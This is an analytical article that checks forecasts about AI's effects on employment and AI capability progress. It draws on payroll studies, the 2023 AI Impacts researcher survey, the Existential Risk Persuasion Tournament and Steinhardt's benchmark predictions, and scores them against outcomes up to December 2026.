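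Mostaque's five-year claim runs until mid-2028. IBM's plan to hire more junior developers counts against it, but the verdict could depend on what "programmer" means. Axios reports that an entry-level developer at IBM used to spend 34 hours a week coding, and Fore says that developers will now do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. If people called developers still have jobs in 2028 but hardly any of them write code, Mostaque could claim to have been right, although most people who heard him in 2023 took him to mean that the jobs would disappear.

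Some commentators expected little to happen. The economist Paul Krugman argued in the New York Times at the end of March 2023 that language models "in their current form" should not change economic projections for the next year, and probably not by much for the next decade. He reasoned that businesses had taken many years to learn to use earlier technologies well. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, argued that month in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* that regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy, including health care and education. The US unemployment rate was about 3.5% when they wrote and still below 5% at the end of 2025.

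| Claim | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: AI exposes the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Press version: AI could eliminate 300 million jobs | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Eloundou and colleagues: 19% of workers have at least half their tasks exposed | No date | Cannot be scored as a job forecast |
| Krishna: AI and automation replace 30% of 26,000 back-office roles at IBM | May 2028 | Not yet due |
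| World Economic Forum: 83 million jobs eliminated and 69 million created | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mostaque: most outsourced coders in India are gone | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Mostaque: no programmers | Mid-2028 | Not yet due |
| Krugman: no reason to change projections for the next year | Early 2024 | Right |
| Krugman: probably no large effect on projections for the next decade | 2033 | Not yet due |
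| Andreessen: AI will not cause unemployment | No date | Cannot be scored |

Only two of the ten claims have passed their deadlines and can be scored. Krugman's correct prediction was the easier of the two to get right, because hardly any technology changes a national economy within a year.

### What American payrolls show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by the exposure ratings that GPT-4 had produced for *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five groups.

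Employment records show no general collapse in jobs. Total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since

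$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 0.81,$$

young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

The 19% is easy to misread, as the 300 million was. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports in a headline that entry-level employment is "down 19% in AI-impacted fields", although the text below gives the comparison correctly. Entry-level employment in those fields fell 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations.

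The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

Exposed occupations differ from other occupations in many ways, so something other than AI could have caused the gap. Many are office jobs in industries that hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and stopped when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other characteristics.

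| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring is harder to rule out, but the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where the hiring boom was most notorious. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had also returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it instead of only undoing a boom.

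Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Perhaps demand for young graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Payroll data can't easily separate these possibilities. A similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree, which gives the AI explanation some support.

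Anthropic publishes data, by occupation, on whether users of its chatbot Claude hand over whole tasks or work through them with its help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use Claude as an assistant. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern, though one company's users may not be typical.

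The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms, than in national surveys, though government administrative records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. It seems likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but 19% is better read as the size of the gap than of AI's effect.

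### The Danish registers

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers whether they used chatbots, linked the answers to government records, and compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT came out. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

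This design has an advantage over the American one because it uses information on who adopted AI instead of assuming that exposed occupations did. But if a company's AI use hurts the job prospects of users and non-users alike, comparing the two groups won't detect the harm. A study of people who already have jobs also reveals little about people who were never hired, although Humlum and Vestergaard also compared whole workplaces and found no clear effects there. Their records ended in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

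The workers reported saving only about 3% of their time. A saving that small could hardly change anybody's pay or hours, and it is also a reason to doubt that chatbots caused the early part of the American gap. Employers may hold back on hiring when they expect AI to do the work soon, even if it can't yet. Or the early part of the gap may have had other causes, and AI widened it later.

### Totals for the whole economy

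In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, asked whether the mix of American occupations was changing unusually fast. They used an index of the form

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}|$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is occupation $i$'s share of all workers at time $t$ and $s_{i,0}$ is its share at the start. The index gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Since ChatGPT's release it had risen only about one percentage point faster than it did in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

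This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the index could easily miss what the payroll researchers found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs, which is hard to see in a national survey of occupations.

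The newest aggregate estimate looks more alarming. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The trend would have produced about 33.4 million such jobs, but there were 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

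More than half of the 1.5 million "missing" jobs therefore never existed, and their number depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The timing also weakens the case for AI as the main cause. The decline began in April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and few companies were using it, but interest rates had been rising for a year. The researchers mention higher rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. The report's subtitle, as given in the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research*, is worded more confidently and begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

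A second result in the report comes closer to testing AI's role. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it had hardly changed. This agrees with the payroll data on young workers, but the drop is modest, and industries that use AI widely also differ from the rest in other ways.

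Employer surveys give mixed results. Fore cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. IBM, in an article about its own hiring, cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of chief executives said that AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. Both findings could be true of different companies, but plans and impressions are much weaker evidence than payroll records.

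### Fewer hires instead of mass layoffs

In 2023, people who expected AI to destroy jobs mostly imagined layoffs. If these had happened on a large scale, more workers in exposed occupations would have left their jobs, older employees would have suffered along with younger ones, and total employment in those occupations would have fallen. The ADP data through June 2026 show none of these effects. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

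The forecast that AI would have little effect fits the employment totals well, and it may also prove consistent with the gap among young workers if education or some other cause explains that gap. But someone who made that forecast had no reason to expect a gap that appears mainly among workers under 26, is concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI, and widens every year. In early 2026, unemployment among young American graduates was 5.6%, which Fore describes as close to its highest level in more than a decade, apart from the pandemic.

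A company can shrink a department substantially without dismissing anyone. To cut its back office by 30% in five years, IBM would need to reduce it by about 7% a year, because $0.93^5 \approx 0.70$. If 10% of the staff resign or retire each year, it can do this by leaving about seven in ten of the vacancies unfilled. These cuts don't show up in layoff figures, but they hurt applicants who never get an interview.

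IBM described this mechanism in May 2023, when Krishna talked about slowing recruitment and a spokesperson said part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. Krishna's prediction was closer to what happened to young workers than predictions of mass layoffs or of no effect, but he was describing a plan for his own company, which he had the power to carry out. He also expected the effect in back offices, whereas the payroll data show it across exposed occupations. IBM, however, now plans to hire more beginners.

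## The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Most of the forecasts so far came from people who volunteered them in public or were asked for them by journalists. In October 2023, AI Impacts instead emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published in 2022 in a leading AI journal or at one of five leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts received replies from 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, or 15%.

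The survey's best-known question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts randomly split the respondents in half. One half estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

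Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points. Its density for HLMI arriving after $t$ years is

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

where $k$ sets the shape, $\theta$ stretches the curve in time, and the denominator makes the total probability 1. According to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median answers in the half that named years were 5, 20 and 50. With $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$, the curve gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates, which is close to what such a person said. It also fills in the dates between them, for example 24% after ten years.

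A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass exactly through three points. Adamczewski shows a bad case in which a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% in the fitted curve. But when he switched to curves that pass through every point, the pooled result hardly changed.

To pool the curves, Grace and colleagues took the average probability at each date:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

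Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gave to HLMI arriving within $t$ years. Averaging these probabilities can hide disagreement. If half the respondents are certain that something will happen by 2100 and the other half are certain that it won't, the pooled forecast is 50%, a probability that none of them gave. Adamczewski found roughly this pattern in the answers about the automation of all jobs, with one large group near 0% for 2100 and another near 100%.

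### Two questions, 69 years apart

The survey asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled dates from the three surveys in the series were:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
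| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations makes little sense. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption, or may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. The people who answered about full automation had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the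 last automated.

The last of these seems the most plausible main cause, because naming a job that is hard to automate makes automating every job look harder. Expecting disruption could add 69 years only if many respondents thought a catastrophe was likely. Respondents most often picked the last job to be automated from the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes their own jobs.

Other answers conflict in the same way. Respondents expected HLMI to arrive before machines replaced AI researchers, even though HLMI covers AI research. They also expected machines to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 2050, three years after they expected machines to do everything better than people.

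Even for HLMI alone, the forecast depended heavily on the question's wording. The pooled 50% date was 17 years away when people named years for fixed probabilities and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The headline date of 2047 weights the two equally, since nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers. Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, pooling them by the median instead of the average, and got a 50% chance by 2073. He found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the later date for full automation, so most readers saw only the HLMI date.

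The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey, which was conducted only about 14 months before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers probably changed their minds. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the added venues gave nearly the same HLMI date as the rest. The forecast was probably not very firm to begin with, since it moved so far in so little time.

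The predicted dates for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

### Ten tasks compared with events

Respondents also made forecasts for 39 narrower tasks. They were to count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory with ample money and staff could get AI to do it after less than a year of trying. A successful demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but a task without one may be feasible too, since perhaps nobody has tried it.

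The table below compares the forecasts for ten of the tasks with what had happened by December 2026. Grace and colleagues give exact waiting times only for the six tasks forecast to take longest, so some of the other dates are ranges.

| Task | Median year | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Done by about 2025 | Up to −3 |
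| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | By 2028 | Done by December 2025 | Up to −3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2028–2033 | Done in November 2025 | −2 to −8 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | About 2028–2033 | Done in effect in April 2026 | −2 to −7 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular open-source software | About 2033 | Done in August 2025 | About −8 |
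| Carry out a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Arguably done in May 2025 | About −17 if it counts |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done in September 2026 | −24 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | By 2028 | Not done | Not yet due |
| Assemble any Lego set with a general-purpose robot | About 2028–2033 | Not done | Not yet due |
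| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not done | Not yet due |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. In August 2025, AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched flaws in open-source programs, including real ones that the organisers had not planted. The robot runner, built by the phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, which is faster than the human world record, so it would presumably also win a race a quarter as long.

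The date for the payment website is approximate because there is no official test, and a strict judge could dispute whether the early ones were secure. The research paper is the most debatable case. The start-up Intology said that its system Zochi had written a paper that a leading conference on computational linguistics accepted, but people had helped with the figures and formatting. If that help disqualifies the paper, the forecast's error is smaller, but the forecast would be right only if no AI succeeded until the 2040s.

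In the mathematics task, an AI receives a list of problems "such as the Millennium Prize problems" and has to solve one without further human input. The Millennium problems are seven questions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The solution came just under three years after the survey, in which respondents had expected the task to take 27 years.

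Whether the agents did this without human input is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the forecast is hardly more accurate. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Moving the date by a year or two in either direction would still leave the forecast off by more than 20 years.

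Good forecasters should see about half of all events arrive before their median dates, so some early arrivals don't show that the forecasts were wrong. The order of the tasks is a clearer mistake. Respondents expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem last of the 39 tasks, but it solved one before any robot could assemble an arbitrary Lego set. They seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. Mathematics was easier for AI than that ranking implied, partly because its answers are easy to check.

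None of the undone tasks is clearly overdue, so every error in the table is negative, and the table can't yet show whether respondents were too optimistic about anything. Some of the 39 tasks were also impossible to date correctly. Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from the 2016 survey, including ones that AI could already do, such as writing simple Python code, but the fitted curves start on the day of the survey and can't give an earlier date.

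### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey offers a fairer test because many of its forecast dates have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked its 32 task forecasts in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine.

He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19 in the copy on AI Impacts' blog, but 0.21 in the copy on its main website. He also tested whether the experts would have done better if they had expected everything sooner or later:

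| Version of the forecasts | Brier score on the blog | Brier score on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled between tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The website copy also lists all 32 forecasts and verdicts, and recalculating the score from that list gives 0.2125. With so few forecasts, changing one debatable verdict is enough to produce the lower figure of 0.19, for example if Levermore had marked writing good Python code as not done.

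In both copies, the original forecasts beat all the shifted ones, so the experts were not consistently too early or too late. The test is rather coarse, though, because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Making every predicted wait 1.2 times longer therefore drops five tasks from 50% to 10% at once.

The comparison with shuffled dates makes the experts look too good. A more demanding baseline is a forecaster who also expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved but, having no idea which, gave each a probability of 28%. That forecaster would have scored 0.22. The experts therefore predicted the overall pace well, but their knowledge of which tasks would come first barely improved their score. Levermore's rounding made their score worse, by 5–10% on his estimate.

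He noted that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts' median forecasts were 2020 for beating the best players at new levels of Angry Birds, 2021 for StarCraft, and about the start of 2022 for folding laundry as well as a shop worker. He found that AI had done none of these by February 2023. It is still too early to identify such overoptimistic forecasts in the 2023 survey.

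Later events widened the difference between fields. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 35 years, or 2051, which was about 26 years too late. For the 5 km race, they predicted ten years, or 2026, which was almost exactly right. The 2023 respondents pushed the race date back by at least a year or two, which made it less accurate.

### Who answered, and how carefully

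The survey's sample is much less subject to the selection effect than a collection of famous predictions. A survey reaches people who would never post a forecast online, and AI Impacts described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions would not be the main ones to reply. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive.

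Still, 85% of those invited did not answer. In the revised paper, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. The survey therefore underrepresented staff at the companies building the largest models, who may have known what was coming.

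People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so full participation might have produced a slightly earlier date. Most of the other traits the researchers checked had no clear connection with the HLMI answers. That is reassuring, but people who replied may still have differed from those who didn't in traits the researchers didn't measure.

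Lack of effort is probably a bigger problem than non-response. AI Impacts estimated that the median respondent would need 16 minutes for the whole survey. Participants could claim $50 or give it to charity, whether or not their forecasts came true (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some answers were also careless. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, even though the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

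Respondents were experts in AI rather than forecasting, and most worked on narrow problems that gave them little reason to think about Lego or house wiring. Someone who trains image classifiers may know no more about the future of robot hands than a well-read outsider. The answers are also anonymous, so respondents can't build a reputation for accuracy, and readers can't tell who was right.

AI Impacts has since carried out another round of the survey. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". That October, AI Impacts published answers about the survey's methods, but not the results. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

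## Forecasting tournaments and predicted benchmark scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, unlike the AI Impacts survey, took months and paid accurate forecasters more. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2023. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

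### Four rounds of argument

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined an online group of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another debate. In the last round, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and gave final answers.

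The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers could pay accuracy prizes later, but 2100 was too far away for such prizes to motivate participants. For distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned a reward.

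Reciprocal scoring is based on the theory that people who think carefully about a question can predict what other careful people will conclude. But it also rewards knowing the group's habits, including its mistakes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

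Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite attempts at persuasion, "neither side materially moved the other's views" after four months. Some participants blamed the format in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said they usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by then.

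Another commenter there noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The experts in the tournament were therefore probably more interested in the dangers of AI than experts in general.

### The first 38 results

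By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Three of the 38 concerned language model benchmarks, on which AI did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probabilities forecasters had given to the actual results, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Experts | Superforecasters |
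|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, from school to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave probabilities more than twice as high as the superforecasters' on all three. Both groups thought an Olympiad gold medal as early as 2025 was even less likely.

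Giving a low probability to one result that then happened does not show that forecasters were poorly calibrated, since even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised. Three surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones because the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores.

The groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

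Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that AI and climate experts both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate but the climate experts less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps specialists in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which improves their forecasts only if it does. The AI tests, including the Olympiad, were also only four of the 38 questions, so even a large difference on them barely changes the overall result.

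The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like dropping from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

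Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. Extreme guesses have little effect on a median, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Taking the median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why it did not make the AI forecasts accurate. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

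The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. According to Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. But accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks.

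A commenter on the 2023 announcement quoted the institute's finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. People who give similar near-term forecasts will get similar scores, whatever they expect by 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may separate the two groups better.

### Steinhardt compares the forecasters

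Forecasters had already predicted scores on MATH and MMLU before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes. Its forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

The forecasters did badly in the first year. They predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%. Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, and in July 2022 he began publishing his own forecasts.

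In August 2023 he compared his record with those of Hypermind, Metaculus and the tournament's participants. By then the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The three forecasts below, all for MATH, varied in accuracy.

| Forecast | Range | Actual score | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind in 2021, for June 2022 | Central forecast 12.7%, over 20% very unlikely | 50.3% | Far above the range |
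| Steinhardt in July 2022, for June 2023 | Median slightly above 69.6% | 69.6% | At his 41st percentile |
| Tournament superforecasters in their first round, for 2024 | 95th percentile at 55% | Already 69.6% in June 2023 | Above the 95th percentile, a year early |

The 41st percentile means that Steinhardt had given a 59% chance to a higher score, so he slightly overestimated the result. On MMLU the result fell at his 66th percentile, so he slightly underestimated it. The superforecasters' first-round forecast was so low mainly because they had missed Minerva's result, and they raised their forecast considerably in later rounds.

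Metaculus gave ranges similar to Steinhardt's and did slightly better. Hypermind's range for MATH in 2023 was narrower than his and still contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range. Hypermind's median for MMLU in July 2022 was only 72.5%, though Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt could not score its participants directly. Instead, he used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of the outcome to estimate the probability that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated forecast, this probability should be about 5%. It was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU for the AI experts, and 7% for Steinhardt's own MATH forecast.

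Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He was ranking his own forecasts along with the others, and he acknowledged that two benchmarks are a very small sample. In the institute's later scoring against real outcomes, the experts also did better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the second year as evidence that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated while superforecasters had not. But some of the improvement may come from a change in what Steinhardt counted as an expert forecast. He relied mostly on hallway conversations in 2022, whereas in 2023 he used written probabilities from people who had a little money at stake and had presumably thought harder.

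Steinhardt's good result on MATH also depended on the rules. The researchers who achieved 69.6% had another method that scored about ten points higher, but his rules excluded it because of the data used in training. If it had counted, he would have been too cautious on both benchmarks.

GPT-4, which would go on to hold the MMLU record, already existed while people were still forecasting. One participant skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score.

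### The same error on newer benchmarks

Later forecasters also underestimated progress, even with all these results to learn from. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes forecasts that he and others made from August 2025 for a newer panel at the Forecasting Research Institute. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

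Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, were also too low. Todd expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd says the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most.

Todd chose which of the panel's questions to discuss, so his examples may not be typical. Besides these two misses, he made three forecasts whose results were within his ranges or on course to be. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, which he considers correct.

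He thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He had treated a gain from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it can represent as much progress as a later gain from 10% to 20%. He also wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

### What Steinhardt expected of a model in 2030

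In June 2023 Steinhardt published a much longer-range set of forecasts, *What will GPT 2030 look like*. He extrapolated trends to estimate the abilities of a hypothetical 2030 large language model, which he called GPT2030. He doubted that it would be "GPT-4 but a bit better". The models of 2026 already show that he was right about that, but most of his specific forecasts don't come due for about three years.

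| Forecast for 2030 | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that it beats a university's mathematicians at proving theorems | AI has proved far harder theorems, but nobody seems to have run the test | Not yet due, very likely to come true |
| Better than people at coding and hacking | Strong at both, with no agreed test for "better" | Not yet due |
| Handles words five times as fast as people think | Common models write at about that speed | Not yet due, looks right |
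| Enough computing power to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work | Companies rarely publish the figures needed | Not yet due |
| Works for several human-equivalent days without help | Hours, at 80% reliability | Not yet due |
| 40% that it can assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself | Robots still can't assemble an arbitrary Lego set | Not yet due |

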